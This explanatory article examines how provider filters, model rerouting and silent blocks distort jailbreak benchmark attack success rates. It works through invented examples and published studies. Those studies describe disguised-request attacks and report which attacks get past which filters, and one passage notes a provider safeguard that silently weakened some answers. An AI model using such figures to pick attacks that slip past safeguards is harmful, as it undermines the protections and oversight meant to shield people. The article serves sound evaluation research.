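# Does a jailbreak benchmark test the model or the filter in front of it?

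## What stands between a test prompt and the model?

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make an AI model produce something its developers trained it to refuse, such as working malware or instructions for making a poison. Researchers use jailbreak benchmarks to measure how often these attempts succeed. A benchmark is a fixed set of harmful requests, some worded plainly and some disguised. An evaluator sends these requests, called probes, to an AI system one at a time. A judge, which may be a person, a set of rules or another AI model, labels each reply harmful or harmless. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of probes that draw a harmful reply.

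Companies that sell access to large language models (the text-writing programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) rarely offer the model alone. They add separate screening software, which can block a test prompt before the model processes any of it. When that happens, a low attack success rate (ASR) may reflect the filter rather than the model's alignment, as people tend to assume. Alignment here means the model's own trained tendency to refuse harmful requests.

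### One request, followed through

Suppose an evaluator sends a request for help writing malware that steals saved passwords. Products differ, and few have every layer described here.

The first check is on the sender. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Cybersecurity checks*, the company monitors customers' traffic to its strongest cybersecurity models. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can suspend access for one end user or a whole organisation, and requests then return errors with a policy code. A malware request can therefore fail because of earlier requests from the same account. A benchmark run sends many harmful requests from one account, which is presumably close to the pattern this monitoring is meant to catch.

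The input filter comes next. It is a separate rule or classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) that screens the request before the model processes it. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which covers the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, lists four main categories, each graded for severity: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. An optional classifier looks for jailbreak attempts. When a filter blocks the prompt, Azure returns an error instead of an answer. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, discards the call to the model and returns a message that the customer wrote in advance, according to its *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*.

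Filters also vary in what they cover. Malware doesn't clearly fit any of Microsoft's four main categories, whereas AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* lists a "misconduct" category for requests about criminal activity. The same test prompt might well pass one company's filter and be blocked by the other's.

Some providers hand flagged requests to a different model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 launched with safeguards that pass certain cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes similar rerouting to GPT-5.2. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, users of its apps see a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. Developers who connect their own software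 to Claude have to turn this fallback on. Without it, they receive a refusal code for a blocked request, with no text if the block came before the model wrote any.

The switch can also last beyond the request that caused it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes "sticky routing," in which later turns of the same conversation may go straight to the substitute for roughly an hour. In a multi-turn test, one flagged turn could therefore send the rest of the conversation to the substitute. An evaluator who attributes those answers to the requested model would be grading the wrong model.

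If the malware request gets past all this, it reaches the model along with the system prompt, standing instructions that the company running the product places before the user's text. These may tell the model to avoid a subject or to stick to customer service. The system prompt works only by influencing the model's response, and if the model refuses as a result, the user sees what looks like an ordinary refusal.

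The model itself may now decline in a sentence or two, offer something safer, or write the malware. From here on, a probe has *reached* the model if the model under test has processed it and no filter or substitute model has answered first. Only probes that reach the model can provide evidence about its alignment.

The answer then passes through an output filter, a separate classifier or rule that screens it before the user sees it. Azure usually returns a filtered answer with no text and a code that identifies the content filter as the reason. AWS replaces the answer with a message the customer has prepared. If the answer was already appearing word by word, the user may see it stop partway. According to one version of Anthropic's documentation on such interruptions, the company supplied no refusal message, so any message the user read came from the app's developer.

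The judge comes last. It belongs to the evaluator, not the product, and cannot refuse a request. It gives a verdict on whatever the product returns, which could be malware, a polite refusal, a stock message, an error or an empty string.

### What training changes and what a filter changes

A trained refusal is part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any text. When a company keeps a model on its own servers, the company has to train the model further to change that refusal.

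A filter is a separate program from the model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak filters, which it calls guardrails, describes them as controlling a model's interactions without altering its weights. Google's *Safety and content filters* says that the filters act as a barrier but "don't directly influence the model's behavior". When a filter blocks a Gemini answer, it clears the text and gives the model no feedback. The model is unchanged and would write the same sort of answer to the next person who asked.

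Customers can adjust many filters. AWS lets them set the strength for each category from none to high, separately for prompts and answers. Microsoft describes all of Azure's default safety policies as configurable. Google's adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but customers cannot adjust its filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information. Two evaluators can therefore use the same Gemini model and still test different systems. Here, "system" means the model together with its filters, system prompt, settings and any routing between models.

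Filters can also change quickly. AWS periodically updates the models behind its filters without any action from the customer. Anthropic changed the biology classifier on Fable 5 on August 6, 2026, about two months after releasing the model. It made the change on its own platforms first, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow, so for a while the same model had different filters depending on where a customer bought access. Google, however, does not change its adjustable filters once it has released a model version. On Azure, requests go through unfiltered if the filtering system is down or too slow, so even two runs with identical settings may differ.

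Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presents Claude Fable 5.1, which is open to general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Running the same jailbreak benchmark on both would be close to a controlled experiment on the effect of the safeguards. If the safeguards are the only difference, any gap between the two scores would come from them.

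Model and filter are not always clearly separate. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post on the safeguards around its GPT-6 Astra model, the company layers trained refusals, classifiers and later review of logged activity. It also applies a stricter "model-behavior boundary" to accounts it rates as higher risk, so the model's own refusals vary with the account. Some of OpenAI's classifiers work on activations, the model's internal signals while it processes text. Wang and colleagues have a category for filters that act at this stage. When such a filter stops a test prompt, the model has already processed at least part of it, so the block doesn't fit neatly as either an input or an output block. It still comes from a classifier, though, and is no evidence of a trained refusal.

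### The pipeline as a formula

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, reduce the filtered system to one expression:

Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

The formula reads from the inside out. P is the prompt, a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The inner Filter is the input filter. It returns P unchanged if it classifies P as safe, and otherwise returns either a prepared reply or ⊥, a symbol for "no content". LLM is the large language model, treated as a function that takes one sequence of tokens and returns another. The outer Filter is the output filter, which treats the model's answer the same way. Xin and colleagues use one symbol for both filters, although a real product may run different classifiers at different strengths on the prompt and the answer.

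The notation does not define LLM(⊥), so the sensible reading is that when the inner filter blocks, the pipeline stops and the model never runs. The expression also omits account checks, routing and the system prompt.

What makes the formula useful is that it separates two events which both go by the name of a successful attack. Let G be the harmful goal of the request, here a working password stealer, and let Judge return 1 if an answer fulfils G and 0 if it doesn't. The first event is

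Judge(LLM(P), G) = 1

which holds when the model, with no filters around it, gives a harmful answer. The second is

Judge(Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), G) = 1

which holds when a harmful answer makes it all the way to the user.

If the filters only pass or block, and the model answers the same way each time, the second event implies the first: harmful text that reached the user must have come from the model. The reverse does not hold. A 0 on the second line is compatible with a model that refused, and equally with a model that would have complied had it received the request. (Models in fact vary their answers, so Wang and colleagues work with the probability of a harmful answer, but the asymmetry survives.)

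Both papers count a jailbreak as successful against a filtered system only if the prompt gets past both the filter and the model's own training. Xin and colleagues object that earlier studies mostly tested models alone, and so may have overstated how well the attacks would work against real products. An evaluator makes the opposite mistake by testing a commercial product through its public interface, filter included, and reporting the result as if it described the model alone. Researchers use the term "attack success rate" (ASR) for both measurements. The baseline ASR in Xin and colleagues leaves the filters out, while Wang and colleagues define ASR with the filter in place.

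### Blocks that look alike

Two products can block the malware request at different points. In one, the input filter stops it and the model never runs. In the other, the model writes the malware in full and the output filter discards it. Users of both products may see the same message. AWS offers a checkbox that applies the blocked-prompt message to blocked answers as well. On Azure, the error text for a blocked prompt begins "The response was filtered", as an example from Microsoft shows, although the model had not written a response.

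The model did not refuse in either product. In the second it complied, which is the behaviour an alignment test is meant to detect, but the evaluator sees a safe result.

The stock messages make this worse because they resemble a model's own refusals. Wang and colleagues give "Sorry, I cannot assist with that" as a typical replacement for a blocked answer, and many models decline in nearly the same words. Labels can mislead too. When a classifier declines a request, Anthropic attaches the code "refusal". Such codes often do identify the layer that acted, but only if the evaluator keeps them, and they can be lost in the many layers of software between a provider's server and a spreadsheet of results. A *silent block* is a filter's refusal that the evaluator's records do not distinguish from the model's own.

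Providers have occasionally designed the intervention to be invisible. The documentation for Fable 5, released in June 2026, described a safeguard that would "limit effectiveness" on requests about building frontier AI models without notifying the user (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). After protests, Anthropic made the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". The policy concerned AI development, which is not a usual subject of jailbreak tests, but under the original design an outside tester would have received a weaker answer with no sign of what had weakened it.

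Developers' own figures can leave the same doubt. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. Training may explain the improvement, but OpenAI does not say in the text of its post whether the classifiers were running in that test. It does specify that the cyber safeguards were off in a different experiment, which tested whether the models would attack the test environment.

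A filter can largely determine a model's benchmark score, even on a test that isn't meant to measure safety. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) gave 25 models 600 logic puzzles hidden in harmless fictional documents. Content filters blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of them. The model came last on the main table, scoring 0.023 out of 1 for recovering the facts of the puzzles, but it scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 puzzles that got through. This is a single-author preprint, and the blocking of innocent puzzles is weak evidence of how the same filter treats harmful requests. Still, a jailbreak test counts a block as a safe outcome, so similar blocking there could make an unsafe model look safe. If only 14 of 600 probes got through, a model with no trained refusals could give a harmful answer to all 14 and still have an ASR of about 2.3%.

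## What does an attack success rate mean when a filter blocks most of the prompts?

That 2.3% would be accurate for the product but badly wrong for the model. Three different fractions are called "attack success rate", and their values differ once a filter starts blocking probes.

### Three rates with one name

Let N be the number of probes the evaluator sends and R the number that reach the model. Let H be the number of harmful answers the model writes, and D the number that get as far as the user. The *reach rate* is R/N. The three rates are:

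System ASR = D / N

ASR among reached probes = H / R

Model ASR = (H + U) / N

U is the number of blocked probes that would have drawn a harmful answer if the filter had let them through. System ASR describes the product. Model ASR describes the model's own behaviour on the whole test set, and people have this rate in mind when they treat a benchmark score as evidence of alignment. ASR among reached probes describes the model only on the prompts that the filter passed.

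An evaluator with a working judge can always calculate system ASR. Calculating ASR among reached probes also requires R, which silent blocks hide. An output filter hides H as well, so D/R gives only a lower limit on this rate. Nobody can observe U while the filter is running, because U counts answers that the model never wrote.

Without an output filter, D equals H, and system ASR is simply the reach rate multiplied by ASR among reached probes.

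Papers on filtered systems generally report the filter's blocks and the model's refusals as one total, according to *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026). The study separated the two for a text filter in front of two open models. Of every 100 disguised harmful prompts, the filter blocked 28 to 30 and the models refused another 34 to 44. The filter therefore accounted for 41% to 45% of the total, although a reader who saw only the combined figure would probably have credited it with everything.

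### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator sends 400 probes to system A. The input filter blocks 340. The other 60 reach the model, which gives harmful answers to 12 and refuses 48. The system has no output filter, the evaluator's records show which probes the input filter blocked, and for now the judge makes no mistakes.

System ASR is 12/400, or 3%. ASR among the probes that reached the model is 12/60, or 20%. The 20% is imprecise because it comes from only 60 probes. Its 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion estimated from a sample, runs from about 12% to 32%.

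Model ASR takes a few more steps:

1. The evaluator knows what the model did with 60 probes. They contribute 12 harmful answers to the total.
2. The model never processed the other 340. Each would have drawn either a harmful answer or a harmless one, so U lies somewhere between 0 and 340.
3. If the model would have refused all 340, U is 0 and model ASR is 12/400, or 3%.
4. If the model would have complied with all 340, U is 340 and model ASR is (12 + 340)/400 = 352/400, or 88%.

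The results fit any number of harmful answers from 12 to 352 equally well, had all the probes reached the model. If N is the number of probes, R the number that reached the model, and H the number of harmful answers observed, then model ASR lies between H/N and (H + N − R)/N. The gap between these limits is the share of probes that the filter blocked, here 340/400, or 85 percentage points.

The lower limit equals the system ASR, so reading the 3% as the model's score gives the model the most favorable score the results allow.

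The evaluator's records help a little. Without them, we couldn't rule out that the filter blocked all 388 probes that drew no harmful answer, and the upper limit would be 100%. The model is known to have refused 48 of those probes, which lowers the limit to 88%.

### Why more probes would not help

Model ASR is *partially identified*, a term that the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) applies to any quantity for which the observed data are compatible with more than one value. The economist Charles Manski, who developed much of the theory, distinguishes identification problems from statistical imprecision in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). Imprecision comes from a limited sample, but identification problems remain however large the sample grows.

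Suppose the evaluator sends 40,000 probes to system A and the other counts grow in proportion, so that 6,000 reach the model and 1,200 get harmful answers. The confidence interval around the 20% narrows to between 19% and 21%, but the limits on model ASR are still 3% and 88%. A careful benchmark paper would normally report the confidence interval, which here would leave out the much larger uncertainty about how the model would answer the blocked prompts.

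*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) derives limits of this kind for data with missing answers, and finds that no analysis of the same data can tighten them without further information or assumptions. The obvious source of that information is a filter-off run, which sends the same probes to the same model with its filters disabled.

One objection is that limits this wide are useless. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, Cochran used worst-case limits for surveys with missing data in 1953 but abandoned them because the results were often very conservative. A model that refused 48 of 60 probes does seem unlikely to comply with all of the other 340. But that is a judgement about how the model would behave, which is what the evaluator set out to measure.

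The evaluator can still make such a judgement, as long as readers can see it. If there are good grounds to think the model would refuse at least half of the blocked probes, U is at most 170 and the upper limit falls to 182/400, or 45.5%. Readers who doubt those grounds can use the 88% limit instead. Manski argues for this approach more generally, because conclusions that rest on weak assumptions can win wide agreement, while strong assumptions invite dispute.

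### A second system with no filter

Suppose the evaluator sends the same 400 probes to system B, which has no filter, and B gives 40 harmful answers. Every probe reaches the model, so all three rates are 10%.

B is less safe than A on this test set, since it delivered 40 harmful answers and A delivered 12. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% Wilson intervals are about 7% to 13% for B and 2% to 5% for A. A company choosing between the two products would have good reason to prefer A if it expected misuse resembling these probes.

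We can't tell from these results which *model* is better aligned. B's model has an ASR of 10%, while A's could be anywhere from 3% to 88%, depending on how A's model would have responded to the 340 probes it never received.

| Blocked probes that would have drawn a harmful answer from A's model | Model ASR of A | Model with the lower ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 340 | 3% | A |
| 28 of 340 | 10% | Neither |
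| 68 of 340 | 20% | B |
| 340 of 340 | 88% | B |

The two models tie if A's model would have complied with 28 of the blocked probes, only about 8% of them, so the results don't show which developer trained its model better. Someone who compares the headline scores, 3% and 10%, will probably conclude that A's developer did, while someone who compares the rates among reached probes, 20% and 10%, will conclude the reverse.

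### Why the 60 are not a fair sample

The 20% success rate can't be assumed to hold for the 340 blocked probes, because the filter blocks probes based on their content. If it had blocked them at random, it would be reasonable to estimate that a fifth of them, or 68, would have succeeded, which would put the model ASR of A at 80/400, or 20%.

Researchers in other fields call this the problem of *selective labels*, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes they can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it through bail. Researchers can observe whether a released defendant turns up for trial or commits another crime, but not what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court presumably tried to detain the riskier people, so the reoffending rate among released defendants is a poor guide to how the detained ones would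 have behaved.

Giving more weight to the probes that reached the model and most resemble the blocked ones might correct for this, but only if such probes exist. If a filter blocks every probe about biological weapons, reweighting can't show how the model responds to them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for sample selection often fail on selective labels, even when the researcher can see everything that influenced the earlier decision.

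An equation in Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, shows exactly what the 20% extrapolation assumes. They study stacks of safeguards around a model. For two layers that receive the same input, the share of attacks that get past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that get past each layer alone, and ρ is the correlation between getting past one and getting past the other. To apply this to system A, treat the filter as one layer and the model's trained refusals as the other. Then p₁ is the reach rate, 0.15, and p₂ is the unknown model ASR. The whole expression must equal the system ASR, 0.03.

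If ρ is zero, p₂ is 0.20, so applying the 20% to all 400 probes assumes that passing the filter is unrelated to drawing a harmful answer. A correlation of just +0.14 would lower A's model ASR to 10%, the same as B's, and a correlation of just −0.17 would raise it to 40%. The results are consistent with any correlation from about −0.88 to +0.42.

There are good reasons to expect a positive correlation, which would mean that the 20% is too high for the test set as a whole. One reason is that the probes that reach the model may be milder, since a filter that grades severity will tend to block the worst requests and pass the borderline ones. A model might answer a vague question about how phishing emails work but refuse to write one. If only the vague question reaches it, the evaluator sees only compliance. Complying with a mild request is also less wrong, so the 12 harmful answers may be less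 alarming than they seem from the count alone.

The probes that reach the model may also be better disguised, and a disguise that gets a request past the filter could also make it harder for the model to recognise. Xin and colleagues saw signs of this with two Llama models that resisted most of the attacks they tried. The prompts and answers from successful attacks on these models tended to be stealthier and to pass the filters more often. If the 60 probes that reached the model are like that, the 20% is its failure rate on unusually well-disguised requests, and it might do much better on plain ones.

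Alotaibi and Ahmed give a more general reason. Some harmful requests are harder to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard, so layers fail on the same requests. In their tests, estimates built from measuring each safeguard separately were lower than the attack success rate of the assembled stack in every comparison precise enough to tell which was higher. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, a weakly aligned model from 2023, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current products.

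But the correlation can also be negative. A filter that is good at spotting disguises may block the probes that would have worked best on the model. In Xin and colleagues' results for Vicuna-7B and OpenAI's moderation filter, for example, an attack called Adaptive succeeded on 98% of requests without the filter, but the filter detected practically all of its prompts. Another attack, CodeChameleon, succeeded on only 12% without the filter, which detected 2% of its prompts.

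In a benchmark with equal numbers of probes from both attacks, nearly every probe to reach the model would come from CodeChameleon. ASR among reached probes would be roughly 12%, understating the model ASR of 55%. In a benchmark made from two other attacks in the same study, ReNeLLM and AdvPrompter, ASR among reached probes would be about 74%, overstating the model ASR of 67%. These figures are calculated from the published rates and assume that, within each attack, the filter's blocks are unrelated to success. The model and the filter are the same in both benchmarks, so the direction of the error changes only because the attacks are different.

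Zhang and colleagues provide a more direct check because they ran the same kinds of prompt with and without the filter. Their published counts allow this comparison for two models and two ways of encoding the request, with 100 prompts in each run.

| Model and encoding | ASR among reached probes | ASR with no filter | Worst-case limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, code | 67% (48 of 72) | 57% | 48% to 76% |
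| InternVL3-8B, formal logic | 36% (25 of 70) | 39% | 25% to 55% |
| Pixtral-12B, code | 61% (44 of 72) | 60% | 44% to 72% |
| Pixtral-12B, formal logic | 44% (31 of 70) | 51% | 31% to 61% |

The attack success rate among probes that reached the model was 10 points higher than the rate with no filter in one case and 7 points lower in another. Some of this difference is probably chance, because the runs were separate and the samples were small. The rate with no filter fell inside the worst-case limits all four times. This was an easy test for the extrapolation, since the filter blocked fewer than a third of the prompts. System A's filter blocked 85%, which leaves far more room for error.

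### When two attack success rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers often compare attack success rates that do not support the conclusions they draw. Their argument depends on the difference between an *estimand*, the quantity a researcher wants to know, and an *estimate*, the number calculated from the data.

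They explain this with an imaginary clinical trial. After three years, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive, against 40% on standard care. These estimates are beyond dispute as a description of the patients in the trial. A doctor wants to know about patients in general, and the survival rates in that wider population are the estimands. Calling the new treatment "superior" also assumes that three-year survival is the right outcome to care about.

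To say what an attack success rate estimates, the evaluator has to specify what counts as a harmful answer, which population of harmful requests the test set represents, and the conditions of the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison between attack success rates meaningful.

Two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable only if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing, a condition called *conceptual coherence*. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this condition, and a published jailbreak study made a similar comparison. It reported an ASR of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. It counted its own method as successful on a request if at least one of 392 sampled answers was harmful, but sampled only one answer per request for the rival. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per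 attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

*Measurement validity* means that each attack success rate accurately measures the quantity it is meant to estimate. It can fail if, for example, test prompts are not harmful or the judge makes more mistakes on one system than on another.

The paper doesn't discuss input or output filters, so applying its conditions to them extends its argument. The claim that system B is less safe than system A easily passes the test of coherence, because both scores estimate harmful answers delivered per probe sent. The claim that A's *model* is better aligned fails the test if it rests on those scores, because B's 10% measures a model alone and A's 3% measures a model behind a filter.

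Comparing the rates among reached probes doesn't fix this, because the two models received different requests. Chouldechova and colleagues warn of a similar problem in comparing ASRs across categories of harm, since the prompts in one category may be much harder than those in another. A filter can likewise leave one model with harder prompts than the other. Even two products with identical reach rates could be impossible to compare this way, if one filter passes mild requests and the other passes disguised ones.

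It is also not enough to state that the filter was on. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the filtered systems had ASRs of 25% to 48% when the filter read the encoded prompt that an attacker would send. The ASR fell to 1% when the evaluators gave the filter the plain request behind it, which a filter in a real product would not have. The researchers note that both set-ups would look the same in an ordinary results table.

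Filters also worsen a familiar validity problem, which is that some prompts in a benchmark are not really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts on political activities from an earlier jailbreak study. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy in question for only one prompt, would be borderline for seven, and would be plainly acceptable for two. A filter that passes mild requests would increase the share of such prompts among the probes that reach the model. If 40 of the 400 probes in the example (10%) were not really harmful and the filter passed 36 of those, they would make up 60% of the probes that reached the model.

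The judge's errors change too. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate of harmful answers, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly flags, and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. They construct a case in which two systems each have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured ASRs are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each.

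A filter can create this kind of difference by itself, because its stock message is easy to recognise as harmless, while a model's long, hedged reply may not be. Suppose the judge catches every harmful answer and never flags a stock message, but wrongly flags one in 50 of the harmless replies that a model writes. About seven of the 40 answers counted as harmful for B would then be harmless, against about one of A's 12. The true rates would be roughly 8.2% for B and 2.8% for A. B would still be less safe, but more than a fifth of the measured gap would have come from the judge's errors.

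## How much of a jailbreak test set do filters stop in practice?

The 85% block rate for System A's input filter was invented. Researchers have measured block rates from 1% to 100% for one widely used filter, depending on the attack.

### Ten attacks against six filters

Those two rates come from Xin and colleagues. They merged five existing benchmarks, removed near-duplicates and kept 417 harmful requests in ten categories. Each request has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, a request for a tutorial on making a bomb is paired with a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved.

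The researchers disguised the harmful requests with ten published attacks. Some search automatically for wording that works, others hide the request in a story or a programming task, and one spreads it over several turns of conversation. They tested five small open models (versions of Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Vicuna) and two commercial ones, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, but did not run every attack on every model.

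The newest target is a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, so the attack success rates are a poor guide to current models. The block rates may be a better guide, since an input filter reads only the prompt. But several attacks tailor their prompts to the target, and companies have also updated their filters.

The six filters were OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, the research filters InjecGuard and GradSafe, and OpenAI's general-purpose model o3, which the researchers prompted to classify texts as harmful or harmless. GPT-4 judged the answers.

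In the main experiment, the researchers ran each model on every prompt with no filter. Separately, they ran each filter on every prompt and every answer. The exception was GradSafe, which they ran only on prompts because it can't handle answers. They therefore know how each model responded to the prompts a filter would have stopped, which avoids the selection problem that made system A's model hard to judge.

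The Adaptive attack, which OpenAI's filter caught almost every time on Vicuna, gave a similar result on Mistral-7B. Without a filter, it drew harmful answers on 99% of requests, but five of the six filters flagged practically all of its prompts. An evaluator who tested Mistral behind any of those five would have measured an ASR of about zero instead of 99%.

For Mistral, the researchers also published how often each prompt both succeeded and was flagged, which is enough to calculate what the ASR would be with only an input filter in place.

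| Attack on Mistral-7B | ASR with no filter | Flagged by OpenAI's filter | ASR behind OpenAI's filter | Flagged by Llama Guard | ASR behind Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 99% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| TAP | 98% | 70% | 28% | 87% | 12% |
| ReNeLLM | 85% | 34% | 53% | 85% | 10% |

Some of the paper's other numbers contradict each other. In its main table, OpenAI's filter flags 70% of the prompts from an attack called DrAttack on Mistral, but a figure puts the rate at 32%. In another row of the table, Prompt Guard flags 97% of prompts and 25% get past it, when at most 3% could. The block rates in the table above match in the paper's main table and figure to within a percentage point.

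When a jailbreak disguises a request, a filter may catch the answer more often than the prompt. OpenAI's filter flagged 3% of CodeChameleon's prompts to Mistral but 36% of the answers. Mistral had given harmful answers to 42% of the requests, so the filter presumably caught most of the harmful answers.

A filter can also reach a high block rate by blocking everything. On plain requests with no jailbreak, Prompt Guard flagged all of the harmful ones and all of the harmless ones, so its near-perfect scores against the attacks don't show that it can detect harmful requests. Xin and colleagues note the over-flagging but still count Prompt Guard among the effective filters. Llama Guard did far better, flagging 96% of the harmful requests and 6% of the harmless ones. The corresponding rates were 77% and 5% for OpenAI's filter, and 99% and 14% for o3.

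### Why the pass rate is not an attack success rate

Under Xin and colleagues' definition, an attack on a filtered system succeeds only if a harmful answer reaches the user. The *pass rate* in their tables doesn't check whether the answer is harmful:

Pass rate = prompts where the filter flags neither the prompt nor the answer / all harmful prompts

If the input filter misses a prompt and the model refuses, the response contains nothing harmful for the output filter to flag. The prompt then counts as a pass, just as it would if the model had written working malware and the output filter had missed it. Better alignment can therefore raise the pass rate, because the model refuses prompts it would otherwise have answered with text the filter catches.

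With OpenAI's filter, the pass rate for the AutoDAN attack was 45% for Llama 3.1 and 37% for Mistral. Without a filter, AutoDAN succeeded on only 6% of requests to Llama, so the filtered system's attack success rate (ASR) can't be higher than 6%. Against Mistral it succeeded on 98%, so nearly everything that passed the filter was harmful, and the filtered system's ASR must be between 35% and 37%. Reading the pass rates as ASRs would wrongly make Llama look like the more dangerous model.

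The system ASR can't exceed either the pass rate or the ASR with no filter, and it can't be lower than their sum minus 100%. For Mistral, that minimum is 98% + 37% − 100% = 35%.

The paper's tables show a pass rate in green when it is below the bare model's ASR and in red when it is above. That comparison fails Chouldechova and colleagues' test of conceptual coherence, because the ASR counts harmful answers while the pass rate counts anything the filter doesn't flag. The pass rate can only overstate the system ASR, though, so a pass rate close to zero means the filter stopped the attack. The flaw doesn't affect the paper's main conclusion that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack tested.

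Xin and colleagues inferred from the two Llama models' higher pass rates that the attacks that beat those models were stealthier. The evidence for this is weak, because the models' frequent refusals would have raised the pass rates anyway.

The conference version, published in *Findings of ACL 2026*, adds a small experiment that measures the attack success rate against a model and filter together. The TAP attack succeeded on 97.6% of requests to Mistral alone and on 28.4% with OpenAI's filter in place. When the researchers let the attack take the filter into account, its success rate rose to 88.3%, and the average number of search rounds rose from 2.0 to 3.4. The December 2025 preprint by Xin and colleagues has only the fixed attacks, which their designers had mostly built to beat models without filters. High block rates on such prompts are weak evidence that the filter would stop an attacker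 who expected it.

### How many attacks still succeed

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) reports the attack success rate that remains after filtering but not the share of harmful prompts blocked, even though its software records whether a defence rejected each prompt. The study covers 19 attacks and 15 defences, which include input filters, output filters and methods that rewrite or add to the prompt.

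They first tested the defences on Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5, choosing these models because they are easy to jailbreak. Some filters stopped one attack completely or almost completely but had no effect on another. Prompt Guard 2, a newer version of Meta's filter, cut the ASR of the Adaptive attack on Vicuna from 100% to zero, but the ASR of another attack, ReNeLLM, was 91% with no defence and 94% with the filter. A filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, cut the ASR of the DSN attack from 93% to 1% but left Adaptive at 100%.

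The remaining ASR also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Luo and Han count a request as jailbroken if any attempt draws a harmful answer within a fixed query limit, which ranges from 5 to 80 depending on the type of attack. With WildGuard, another input filter, a single run of ReNeLLM succeeded on 25% of requests to Vicuna, down from 60% without the filter. When one success in four runs was enough, it succeeded on 60% with the same filter, down from 91% without it.

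Luo and Han then tried their recommended filter combinations on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard together cut the attack success rate on Gemini by an average of 84.8% across five attacks. One of the five, ReNeLLM, still succeeded on 57% of requests, down from 92%. The average reduction was high because the two filters stopped three of the other attacks entirely.

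A combination of two input filters and two output filters cut ReNeLLM's success rate to 6%. Luo and Han also measured false refusals with 250 harmless questions from XSTest, a benchmark of questions that sound dangerous but aren't. With no defence, Gemini answered all of them. The pair of input filters caused refusals on 1.2% of them, and the larger combination on 7.2%.

The study does not include the strongest commercial models. In pilot runs, the attacks had an ASR of nearly zero on them, which Luo and Han attribute to the providers' "extensive internal safety mechanisms". They add that account-level safeguards could change the results from one run to the next. Neither observation shows how much of the near-zero ASR comes from the models' own training.

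### What the model would have done with the blocked prompts

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, publish both the blocks and the answers. Jev is a model that returns a probability instead of text, here the probability that a request is harmful. The researchers put it in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model, and compared three set-ups:

- The model ran alone.
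- Jev blocked every request that it scored at 0.5 or higher.
- In a tiered version, Jev blocked requests at 0.9 or higher and passed those below 0.3. For requests in between, the model wrote an answer and Jev checked it.

The test set had 720 harmful requests, of which 520 came from AdvBench, an older benchmark, and 200 from the unsafe part of XSTest. None of these requests used a jailbreak. The set also included 250 harmless questions from XSTest.

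| Result | Model alone | Input filter | Tiered filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked at input | None | 698 of 720 (96.9%) | 661 of 720 (91.8%) |
| Harmful requests answered | 527 of 720 (73.2%) | 17 of 720 (2.4%) | 40 of 720 (5.6%) |
| Harmless requests refused or blocked | 3 of 250 (1.2%) | 27 of 250 (10.8%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |

The researchers saved the model's answer to every request, including those that Jev would have blocked. Of the 698 requests that the input filter blocked, the model running alone answered 510 and refused 188. In the filtered system, those 188 requests count as blocked by the filter, and only five refusals by the model remain visible.

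A reply counted as "answered" if it reached the user and contained none of 14 stock refusal phrases. One of the researchers read a random sample of 40 such replies from the model alone and found 34 harmful. The true rate of harmful answers is therefore probably somewhat lower than 73%, but still far above 2.4%.

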